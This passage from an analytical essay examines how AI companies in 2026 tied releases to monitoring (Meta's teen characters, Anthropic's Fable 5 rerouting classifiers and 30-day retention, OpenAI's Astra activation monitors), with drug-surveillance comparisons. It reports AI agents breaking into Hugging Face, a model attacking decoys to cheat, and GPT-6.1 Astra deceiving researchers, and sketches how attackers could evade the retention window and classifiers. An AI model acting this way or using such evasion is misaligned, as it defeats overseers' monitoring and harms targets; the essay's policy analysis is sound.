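That October, Mosseri and Wang promised new controls for early 2026 in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Parents would be able to switch off their children's private chats with characters, block particular characters, and see the topics of conversation. Instead, on January 23, 2026, Meta announced in an update to the same post that teenagers worldwide would lose access to the characters "until the updated experience is ready". This was both a rollback and a deferral, because Meta withdrew a live feature and said it would bring back a new version.

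Part of the release condition is that the new version will come with parental controls, according to a Meta spokesperson. Any parent will be able to see whether it does, but only Meta can measure whether the controls would reveal a dangerous conversation. Diallo (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the company also said the new characters would stick to topics like education, sport and hobbies. That promise adds little, since Mosseri and Wang had described the characters then open to teenagers in almost the same terms.

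Meta's spokesperson said the company cut off teenagers' access when it did because it was already building a new generation of characters and didn't want to build the parental controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, reprinted from The Verge. That explains why the old characters never got the controls, but not why teenagers had to lose access in the meantime, after months of using the characters without parental controls.

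Meta may also have been responding to upcoming trials. *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) points out that the pause came days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta's platforms had exposed children to sexual exploitation. Meta disclosed the pause quietly on a Friday. A second trial, over the harm its apps do to children, was due to start in Los Angeles the following week (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Engadget also mentions that Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about the chatbots out of the New Mexico case. None of this proves a motive, because Meta would have done the same thing that week whether it was worried about a jury or had concluded that the characters were unsafe.

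By the end of November 2026, ten months later, Meta had not announced the characters' return for teenagers. Meanwhile, it had built much of the promised monitoring, but for its general AI assistant, which teenagers could use throughout.

- In April, Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) gave parents who use its supervision tools a list of the topics their child had raised in the past week. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* sets the maximum at ten.
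- By July it had added alerts when a teenager brings up suicide or self-harm, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, reported.
- In October it extended the oversight to the separate Meta AI app, still without showing parents the conversations, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

These tools rely on parents to do part of the detecting and acting, and they work only in families that have turned supervision on. They also give parents little detail. A parent who sees the category "mental health" can't tell exam nerves from something much worse, which is presumably why Meta added the alerts. The assistant stayed available to teenagers from January to April without the topic lists, so Meta clearly wasn't following a general rule that teenagers get no AI until parents can monitor it. Characters arguably warrant stricter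 treatment because people form attachments to them, but Meta didn't give that reason in January.

Meta may also be giving the new version lower priority. In August 2026 the company stopped letting people create or edit AI characters while it concentrated on products built on its newer model, Muse Spark. It announced this at the top of its original post about the character-making tool, Meta (2024), and mentioned neither teenagers nor a return date.

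The courts haven't set one either. New Mexico won the first US jury verdict against Meta over child safety, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). Later that August, Meta settled with 52 other attorneys general. The terms that Meta (2026) published include time limits for teenagers on Instagram, blocks at night and yearly checks by an independent auditor for five years. They don't mention AI characters, so Meta alone decides when the characters are ready.

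### What the companies were waiting for

| Feature | Length of wait | What the condition concerned | Could outsiders check it? | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 face editing | 5 months at most | Blocking and monitoring | No | None prominent |
| GPT-4 image input | 6 months (8 for developers) | Blocking and quality | Partly, at launch | None prominent |
| Voice Engine | 29 months to limited access, at most | Blocking (consent) and public readiness | No | Fraud with other companies' tools |
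| Advanced voice mode | 1 month for first testers | Blocking, quality and server capacity | No | None prominent |
| Deep research in the API | 4 months | Unknown, after OpenAI's correction | No | None known |
| Meta's characters for teenagers | 10 months and continuing | Monitoring by parents; probably legal exposure | Only whether controls exist | Before the pause |

The two conditions that involved monitoring differed in who would do it. OpenAI's own systems and staff monitored DALL-E 2, while Meta planned to give parents a view of their children's chats. Neither company said what share of harmful cases it expected to catch or how quickly.

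Companies probably rely mostly on blocking because they can measure it before launch. They can give a model a thousand forbidden requests and count the refusals, which is how OpenAI arrived at a figure like 97.2 percent. They can't measure detection until real people use the feature, so a company that wants to announce something definite will tend to announce a filter.

Legal exposure is almost certainly undercounted as a reason for withdrawing features. A company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason not to write that it withdrew a feature because of the suit, so outsiders can infer the motive only from the timing, as they could with Meta.

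### What six cases cannot prove

In all six cases, the company had already demonstrated, previewed or launched the feature in some form, which is probably why the cases became public. Once OpenAI had shown its voice mode on stage, it had to explain why subscribers weren't getting it. When a company shelves a feature after an internal review, it doesn't have to explain anything, and nobody outside hears of it. Companies can also restrict live products without announcing it. In 2025, reporters at 404 Media found that Instagram was blocking minors from the tool for making AI characters, and Meta did not immediately respond when they asked about it. The public record also includes the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT's postponed adult mode. The six cases can't show how often companies hold features back, or whether unannounced deferrals have better conditions than announced ones.

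Four features in the table opened fully after a wait and none led to a prominent disaster, but four are too few to show that the approach succeeded. Suppose that all four really were harmless, and that each release of this kind carries the same independent probability p of serious harm. The calculation behind the rule of three then sets (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p could be as high as 53 percent, or about one release in two.

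A larger sample wouldn't show whether waiting helped, because nobody observes the harm that a delay avoids. To know what OpenAI prevented by keeping faces out of DALL-E 2 for five months, we would need to see the same months with face editing switched on. Harm done with Stable Diffusion is weak evidence of what would have happened on OpenAI's servers, because its developer published the model's weights and its loose filters attracted the users OpenAI was trying to keep out.

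Finally, a problem becomes prominent only if somebody notices it. The public learned what Meta's characters were saying to teenagers because journalists and an outside group investigated. If a company releases a feature with poor monitoring and no outsider tests it, the public record will look the same whether or not something went wrong.

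## What happened when AI companies held back whole models in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model because it was too good at breaking into computers. Within four months, both were selling models of that strength with new monitoring. OpenAI dropped another model because the model itself misbehaved. In November Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed other launches because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. Neither company seems to have said beforehand what share of attacks its monitoring had to catch.

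### Claude Mythos, from February to June

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that signs during training pointed to very strong abilities. Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours checking how the model behaved before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had run such a check. At that point the company was worried about damage to its own systems.

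Testing then showed that the model could endanger everyone else. Without human help, it could find and write working attacks on *zero-day vulnerabilities* (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. That skill can help defenders repair flaws or help thieves break in. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It instead gave trusted access to a small number of organizations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work, and called the program Project Glasswing.

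Anthropic said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, but outsiders had no way to tell what would be sufficient. They couldn't find the answer in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and limits the dangers of its models. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that its decision did not stem from that policy. Its assessment under the policy was that catastrophic risks remained low, so anyone who knew only the policy would have expected an ordinary launch. Anthropic held the model back on its own judgment, and it would have to rely on its own judgment again to decide when to widen access.

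Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that by early June the program had grown from about 50 organizations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. On June 9, nine weeks after the limited release and fifteen weeks after staff began using the early version, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was a new model of the same class as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had delayed a level of capability more than a particular product. On the same day, Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. The US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models from June 12 to July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

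### How the Fable 5 safeguards work

Fable 5's safeguards combine blocking with monitoring.

1. A customer sends a request, and classifiers check it for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers.
2. If no classifier flags the request, Fable 5 answers it.
3. If one does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the customer is told about the switch.
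4. Anthropic stores the request and the answer for 30 days, whether or not a classifier flagged anything.
5. Anthropic can then search the stored traffic for new kinds of attack and for abuse that someone has spread over many requests. It also uses the traffic to reduce false alarms.

Rerouting a harmless request by mistake inconveniences the user less than refusing it would. A biology student whose question about toxins trips a classifier still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. This lets Anthropic set the classifiers to flag more requests. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and that she expected harmless requests to trigger the switch less often over time. Anthropic did loosen some safeguards in Fable 5.1. But when the company tells customers about the switch, attackers also learn which wordings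 the classifiers catch.

The weaker model limits the harm only if it can't complete the high-risk requests. Axios reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. The same will have to be true of future fallback models, and the strong model in use today is likely to be the fallback next year.

Storing every request is a response to attackers who split their work across several requests. For example, someone might ask on Monday how a hospital's booking software stores passwords, on Wednesday for a script that tries many logins quickly, and a week later for a way to copy a large database without slowing it down. A programmer might have a good reason to ask any one of these, so they are grounds for suspicion only when seen together. Storing only flagged requests would be better for customers, but it would discard the harmless-looking ones needed to detect this kind of attack.

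An attacker can get around a 30-day window by sending one piece every five weeks, so that two are never in storage at once, unless Anthropic has kept an earlier piece longer for another reason. Few criminals are likely to be that patient, but a government's hackers might be.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no *universal jailbreak*, meaning a single trick that gets past the safeguards for almost any request. Anthropic's own testers had attacked the safeguards, as had outsiders through a bug bounty, in which a company pays people for the weaknesses they find.

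The 5 percent figure measures how often the classifiers flag a session, which doesn't show how well they detect attacks. Suppose 500 out of a million sessions are real attacks. At the full 5 percent, the classifiers would flag 50,000 sessions, and the figure would be the same whether those included all 500 attacks or none. Even if they caught every attack, 49,500 of the flagged sessions, or 99 percent, would be harmless. So the figure mostly measures inconvenience to customers. Neither launch figure gives the miss rate, the share of harmful cases the classifiers fail to flag, which outsiders would need to judge the protection.

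The testing figure is closer to what a release condition needs. But by the rule of three, after 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as three per thousand hours. If a thousand people each spent an hour a week trying to break Fable 5, they might find up to three a week. The real number may well be zero, but the upper limit holds only if the testers were as good as the attackers who came later. The figure also excludes tricks that work for only one dangerous question, because they aren't universal.

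*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, predicts that the first document most corporate security teams share will be a list of prompts that get around the rerouting. If people do start looking for such prompts immediately, Anthropic needed the stored traffic from the first day.

### What the monitoring cost business customers

Some businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their requests or answers. Forrester explains that the 30-day rule overrides those contracts for any traffic to a Mythos-class model. Customers can't opt out, even by using the model through another company's platform. A law firm that had promised clients that no outside company would store their documents would have to stay on an older model, break the promise, or renegotiate it. Ordinary subscribers noticed less of a change because Anthropic already stored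 their conversations for a time.

Anthropic says that it won't use the stored data to train new models or for anything other than safety, that it logs every time a person looks at the data, and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers have to take most of this on trust. Even if Anthropic keeps every promise, a month of confidential requests from thousands of businesses is worth stealing, and there would have been much less to steal under zero retention.

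Forrester also notes that the 30 days match the period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggests that safety monitoring and government visibility have moved closer together. The matching number is weak evidence for that, because the order covers access to models before release, not customers' messages.

Customers lost some privacy, and Anthropic probably could not have avoided that while still looking for abuse across many requests. But it could have made exceptions for vetted customers, as it did for the cyber safeguards with Mythos 5. Hospitals or law firms with known identities and long records seem like reasonable candidates.

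### Was safety the real reason for the delay?

People have also suggested that Anthropic waited because Mythos cost too much to run, or because calling a model dangerous is good advertising.

The evidence that cost was a factor is fairly strong. Anthropic's plans first became public through a data leak in March. A leaked draft announcement described the model as very expensive to serve and said the company was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. By June the price had fallen by more than half, to $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 (a token is a word or part of a word). That was still twice the price of Opus 4.8. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge only until June 22, and the company said it would make the model a standard part of subscriptions again when it had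 more capacity.

Anthropic chose its customers by what they did and allowed them to use the model only for security. A company that was only short of servers could have raised the price and sold to anyone who paid. Cost also doesn't explain why Anthropic built classifiers that send paying customers to a cheaper model. I think the cyber risk explains why Anthropic restricted access in this way, though cost probably affected how long the wait lasted.

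The publicity explanation is that calling a model "too dangerous to release" also advertises its power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who scoffed at the limits on Mythos. But by April 30 OpenAI had restricted its own hacking model, a version of GPT-5.5, according to Clauday's *Sam Altman Eats His Words on Cyber Access*, which cites a TechCrunch story. The reversal suggests that the danger wasn't invented, although a rival might also copy a good advertisement. The model's abilities are better evidence. In one test it took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows, Axios reports.

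Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees publicity as compatible with safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, so that those companies would copy it. He thinks customers and the media can exert similar pressure. On this account, Anthropic wants people to notice when it holds something back, so the publicity it received is weak evidence of whether the caution was sincere.

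Commercial motives may better explain why Anthropic ended the wait than why it began. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before it released Fable 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Forrester's analysts thought that a company about to go public was never going to hold back its best model indefinitely. Penn told Nolan that Anthropic released it then because it had more confidence in the guardrails. Anthropic had never published the standard that the guardrails had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the guardrails improved enough to meet it or Anthropic lowered it to fit its schedule.

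### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI's decision to hold back its model Astra followed an accident. In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking ability with the company's usual safeguards switched off, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI had now seen what a less capable model could do by itself.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its written rules on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a whole new kind of attack given only a general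 goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI acted because a published rule required it to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

Much of what followed was a pause in training rather than a deferral. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold.

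According to the same post, small detectors now read the model's internal activity at every token it produces during training and tests. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destruction, and attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

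That last rule settles in advance what happens when nobody is sure, which is when people are most tempted to let an expensive job keep running. Together the two periods allow about an hour between the first suspicion and the pause, but that hour starts only when the monitoring flags something. An attack that the detectors miss could go unnoticed indefinitely, and OpenAI gave no miss rate. OpenAI did say that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches, or about one extra machine for every five.

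By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. As part of the evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past Astra's own refusals and had to be stopped by classifiers or caught afterward. The post doesn't report how many would get past all the safeguards combined.

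OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face break-in. It gave the model very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy systems nearby that a model could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The company also clarified how the decoy test related to the model's training, which matters because a model can learn to pass a particular kind of test.

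OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with a version of the internal monitoring. Businesses got it first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is doing something unauthorized, it can halt the task. ChatGPT users may then be asked to review the action, while a task running through another company's software simply stops. Asking the user makes sense because the monitor is meant to catch a model that exceeds its instructions, and the user is a likely victim when that happens. It would be a poor defence if the user were a criminal.

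OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra went on sale 27 days after the August 7 announcement, but outsiders can't tell how long the delay was because OpenAI had never published an earlier launch date.

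### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model with a different problem

OpenAI planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 29, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the plan. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Reports differed on how final the decision was. *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (Scripps News, 2026) described a slower rollout while OpenAI worked on stronger protections.

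With Mythos, Anthropic mainly feared what customers would do with a model that worked as intended. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't work as intended, so the natural remedy was a better model. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared it to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and argued that nobody would ask whether to sell such a car. A developer has more reason to care who uses a model like Mythos, which could be misused even when it works properly.

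Tests before launch caught this problem, whereas they had missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. OpenAI already had a monitor for unauthorized actions running on GPT-6 Astra, and it could have released the new model and relied on that monitor. It didn't, which is consistent with its September 1 statement that such monitoring cannot replace a well-behaved model. Occasional halts by a monitor are tolerable, but constant halts would make the product useless. If the monitor's miss rate stays the same, more misbehavior will also go undetected when a model misbehaves more often.

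Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the cause. If OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 that way, the model could pass the tests but still misbehave in use, and OpenAI would then need good monitoring.

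### Anthropic's postponement in November

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones) and delayed some launches. He wrote that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

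Of all the cases so far, this comes closest to holding a capability back until the company can monitor it. Anthropic named a tool, admitted it fell short, and made the launches conditional on fixing it, but didn't publish the standard. Amodei also didn't name the postponed models. They may be Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9, or models that nobody outside the company has seen.

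Separately from the pause in releases, Anthropic moved the start of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*; Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Some headlines tied the January date to the pause in releases, but the January review will decide whether training begins, and the postponed launches have no public date. As of December 1, the two models from November 9 were still Anthropic's newest.

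Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay, but Anthropic was under pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though one day's price isn't enough to tell why the company acted.

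Anthropic's staffing changes are harder to dismiss as publicity. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, employee-level access to its models. Before the postponed models go on sale, those evaluators could measure how many attacks the classifiers miss, if Anthropic asks them to and lets them publish the results.

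## What does drug safety show about tying release to monitoring?

Drug regulators have allowed companies to sell some dangerous medicines only if somebody monitors the patients. Such conditions seem to work well when patients need a recent test to get each new supply, and much less well when a company only promises to study the harm later. AI deployers have fuller records of use than drug makers, but for most AI harms they have no equivalent of a blood test that gives warning in time.

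### Why medicines go on sale before anyone knows their rare harms

Companies usually test a new medicine on several hundred to a few thousand people before selling it. If 3,000 people take it and none has a fatal reaction, the rate of fatal reactions could still be 1 in 1,000 under the rule of three, or a thousand deaths among the first million patients. Trials are also short and tend to exclude people with other illnesses. According to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) after trials that lasted three to six months and enrolled low-risk patients. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* recounts that the FDA approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, on one-year results from two trials.

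Regulators approve a drug and keep looking for harms because requiring much larger trials would make patients who need the drug wait years for it. This search is called *postmarket surveillance*, or *pharmacovigilance* for medicines. About 4 percent of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that the trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

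### How surveillance works

The simplest method relies on spontaneous reports. A doctor or patient who suspects that a drug caused an illness sends a form to the regulator, which in the US collects these reports through a program called MedWatch. Reports can come from any clinic and can describe harms that nobody thought to test for. But according to the rofecoxib study, more than 90 percent of serious reactions go unreported. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so analysts can't calculate a rate of harm from them.

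Regulators can still check whether an event turns up unusually often in the reports on one drug. Suppose 20 of a regulator's 500 reports on a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 200 of its 50,000 reports on all other drugs.

| | Mention liver failure | Don't mention it | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 49,800 | 50,000 |

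The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

[a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/500) / (200/50,000) = 0.04/0.004 = 10

Liver failure is ten times as common among reports on the new drug as among reports on the others. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely, or causes it at all. The 500 reports could be about a drug taken by 5,000 patients or by five million. If the drug treats alcohol dependence, many patients had damaged livers before they took it. A news story about one death can also prompt doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored.

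The ratio can hide a real harm, too. Suppose the drug also upsets patients' stomachs, and they send in another 4,500 reports about that. The 20 cases of liver failure are now 0.4 percent of 5,000 reports, so the ratio falls to 1.

Linked health records supply the missing count of patients who took a drug. Insurers and hospitals already record who receives which drug and who later falls ill. Analysts can join these records to count the cases among everyone who took a drug and compare them with the cases among people on a similar one. The FDA's Sentinel System does this with insurance claims and electronic health records. One study used the records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a US health care company, and included 26,748 people on rofecoxib and 40,405 on its competitor Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley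 Says*. Such a comparison can mislead because doctors chose who got which drug, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

A patient registry goes further by listing everyone who takes a particular drug and regularly collecting information about their health. Registries burden doctors and patients, so regulators reserve them for a few drugs. A registry can also control supply, because a pharmacy can refuse to dispense the drug to anyone who isn't on the list or whose test is overdue.

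### Clozapine: no blood test, no drug

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people whom other drugs haven't helped. In a small share of patients it causes agranulocytosis, a near-total loss of the white blood cells that fight infection, and an infection can then be fatal. Finnish authorities discovered this in 1975, soon after the drug arrived in Finland. *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* reports ten cases, seven of them fatal, among about 3,000 patients, but Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, report 17 cases and eight deaths. Clozapine then disappeared from the market in almost every country.

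Clozapine came back because it helped patients when other drugs did not. In the trial that supported its US approval, 30 percent of patients on clozapine responded, against 4 percent on another antipsychotic. The FDA approved it in 1989 with a rule that *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (1998) calls "no blood, no drug". Patients gave blood every week, a laboratory counted their white cells, and the pharmacy dispensed more tablets only if the count was acceptable. Under later US rules, patients were tested weekly for the first six months, when the risk is greatest, then every two weeks until the end of the first year, and monthly after that.

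*Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias* describes a similar system in Britain, which classes blood test results as green, amber or red. Patients continue treatment after a green result, have more frequent tests after an amber one, and stop treatment after a red one. Patients with two red results in a row are entered in a database that all three British suppliers share, and no supplier may normally provide the drug to them again. The people who set the original limits chose them arbitrarily, apart from leaving a wide margin of safety. A deployer that doesn't know where to set its limits could therefore start with cautious ones and correct them later.

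*Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths* examined the American registry from February 1990 to the end of 1994. It reported 382 cases of agranulocytosis and 12 deaths, which were 62 percent and 92 percent below the 995 cases and 149 deaths that pre-launch research had suggested. About 3 percent of patients with the condition died, compared with the 15 percent implied by the earlier research. That pattern fits an early warning from monitoring, because a patient's white cell count falls before an infection takes hold, which gives a doctor time to stop the drug.

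This comparison is weaker than a trial. The expected figures may have been too high, doctors may have become better at treating infections, and the data came from the manufacturer's own registry. But the error would have to be very large to explain the gap between 149 expected deaths and 12 actual deaths if the blood tests had prevented none.

The rule covered all four jobs of monitoring and made the last one automatic. If the test was missing, the tablets stopped without anyone having to notice a problem and decide to stop them.

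### Natalizumab: a registry that couldn't stop the harm

The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004. By February 2005 three people in the drug's trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare viral infection of the brain. Two died and the third was severely disabled, according to the FDA (2006). The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, suspended sales.

Researchers re-examined the trial participants and found no further cases. In June 2006 the FDA let the drug return under a compulsory program called TOUCH, whose rules appear in the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centers could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Each patient had a brain scan before starting, so that doctors could later tell PML from multiple sclerosis, and check-ups at three months, six months,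 and every six months after that. The FDA openly accepted that people would still die (FDAnews, 2006). At the time nobody could predict who would develop PML, and no treatment existed.

More PML cases followed. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* gives running totals of 42 by March 2010, 372 by June 2013 and 566 by June 2015. If the monitoring was meant to prevent PML, it failed. The check-ups had no equivalent of the white cell count, and by the time a patient had symptoms, the virus was already in the brain.

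Years of data from treated patients eventually made the risk predictable. PML comes from the JC virus, which at least half of all adults carry harmlessly, and a blood test for antibodies shows who has been exposed to it. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) collects the resulting estimates. A patient without the antibodies has a risk of about 1 in 10,000. For a patient with a high level of antibodies, the risk is 1 in 855, rising to 1 in 113 after two to four years on the drug. Doctors can now avoid giving the drug to the people it is most likely to harm, and scan the others often enough to catch some cases of PML before symptoms appear, when patients do better.

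The drug's risk therefore varied almost ninetyfold between patients, and those at highest risk had taken it for longer than the one-year results could have covered. Only wide use over several years could have revealed this. Using the drug while its risks were still being learned was reasonable for people with a disabling disease who knew about the danger and agreed to it. An AI company would find it harder to justify releasing a capability to learn about its harms, because people such as a grandmother who gets a scam call in a cloned voice never agreed to the risk.

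TOUCH also had a gap. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticizes the program for not requiring doctors to do the antibody test or report its result, although the result had become the best guide to who was in danger. Someone has to update a monitoring program when researchers learn what to look for. The restrictions have lasted, and the FDA was still approving changes to the program for a copy of natalizumab in 2026.

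### Rofecoxib: five years on sale

Rofecoxib went on sale in May 1999 with no such conditions. Its trials had largely left out people with heart disease, but many of its customers had heart disease. According to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*, 68.8 percent of arthritis patients aged 65 and over in Western Australia also took heart or circulation medicines.

The FDA received an early warning about rofecoxib in June 2000, in the results of VIGOR, a trial by the manufacturer, Merck, that compared the drug with an older painkiller, naproxen. The trial had 8,076 patients, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5 percent of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks or similar events, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen. Nobody in the trial took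 a placebo, so the difference could have meant that rofecoxib harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it. Merck preferred the second explanation. The drug's label gained a warning about heart risks in April 2002. In September 2004 a trial that did include a placebo showed that rofecoxib harmed the heart, and Merck withdrew the drug, which over 80 million people had used by then.

The *detection delay* is the time from the first harm until somebody knows of it and can act. For rofecoxib, it was about one year if the VIGOR result counts as knowing, and more than five years if only proof counts. Most of the later argument was about whether the VIGOR result should have been enough.

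Spontaneous reports were never likely to establish whether the drug caused heart attacks. A doctor who sees liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old may suspect a drug, but a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis seems unremarkable and is unlikely to be reported. Health records could have helped sooner. *The Tell-Tale Heart* used hospital data to show that heart attacks rose sharply within eight months of the drug's launch, and that hospital stays for them were up 18.5 percent while it was on sale. This is weak evidence that the drug was the cause, because it only compares trends in prescriptions and illness across a whole population, and the researchers already knew what to look for. But admissions for appendicitis and pneumonia didn't follow the same pattern, so people weren't simply going to hospital more.

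David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, estimated in Senate testimony in November 2004 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US (Graham, 2004). His superior disputed the figures at the same hearing (Los Angeles Times, 2004). The study of early detection suggests 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That is probably much too high, because it applies the extra risk in the 2004 trial to all 80 million users, while the trial showed the danger after 18 months of treatment and many people take a painkiller for a few weeks. A registry would almost certainly have brought these estimates closer together.

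Graham mostly blamed the FDA's structure. The office that had approved the drug also decided whether to act against it, and he testified that it responded to bad news about its own approvals with denial. He added that the agency demanded 95 percent certainty of harm before acting, and compared this to leaving the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 80 percent. Graham was himself in dispute with the agency, and a regulator that withdrew every drug it was 80 percent sure was harmful would withdraw some good ones. But the conflict of interest he described is stronger at an AI company, which decides by itself whether to pull a product that it built, launched and earns money from.

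Clozapine sales to a patient stopped unless a test showed that it was safe to continue, whereas rofecoxib was sold to everyone until somebody proved harm. A deployer faces the same choice when it writes a release condition. It can commit to having a feature shut off automatically if the fraud figures are late or too high, or it can promise to review the figures and take appropriate action, which is easier to agree to but much easier to ignore.

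### Promises to study a drug later

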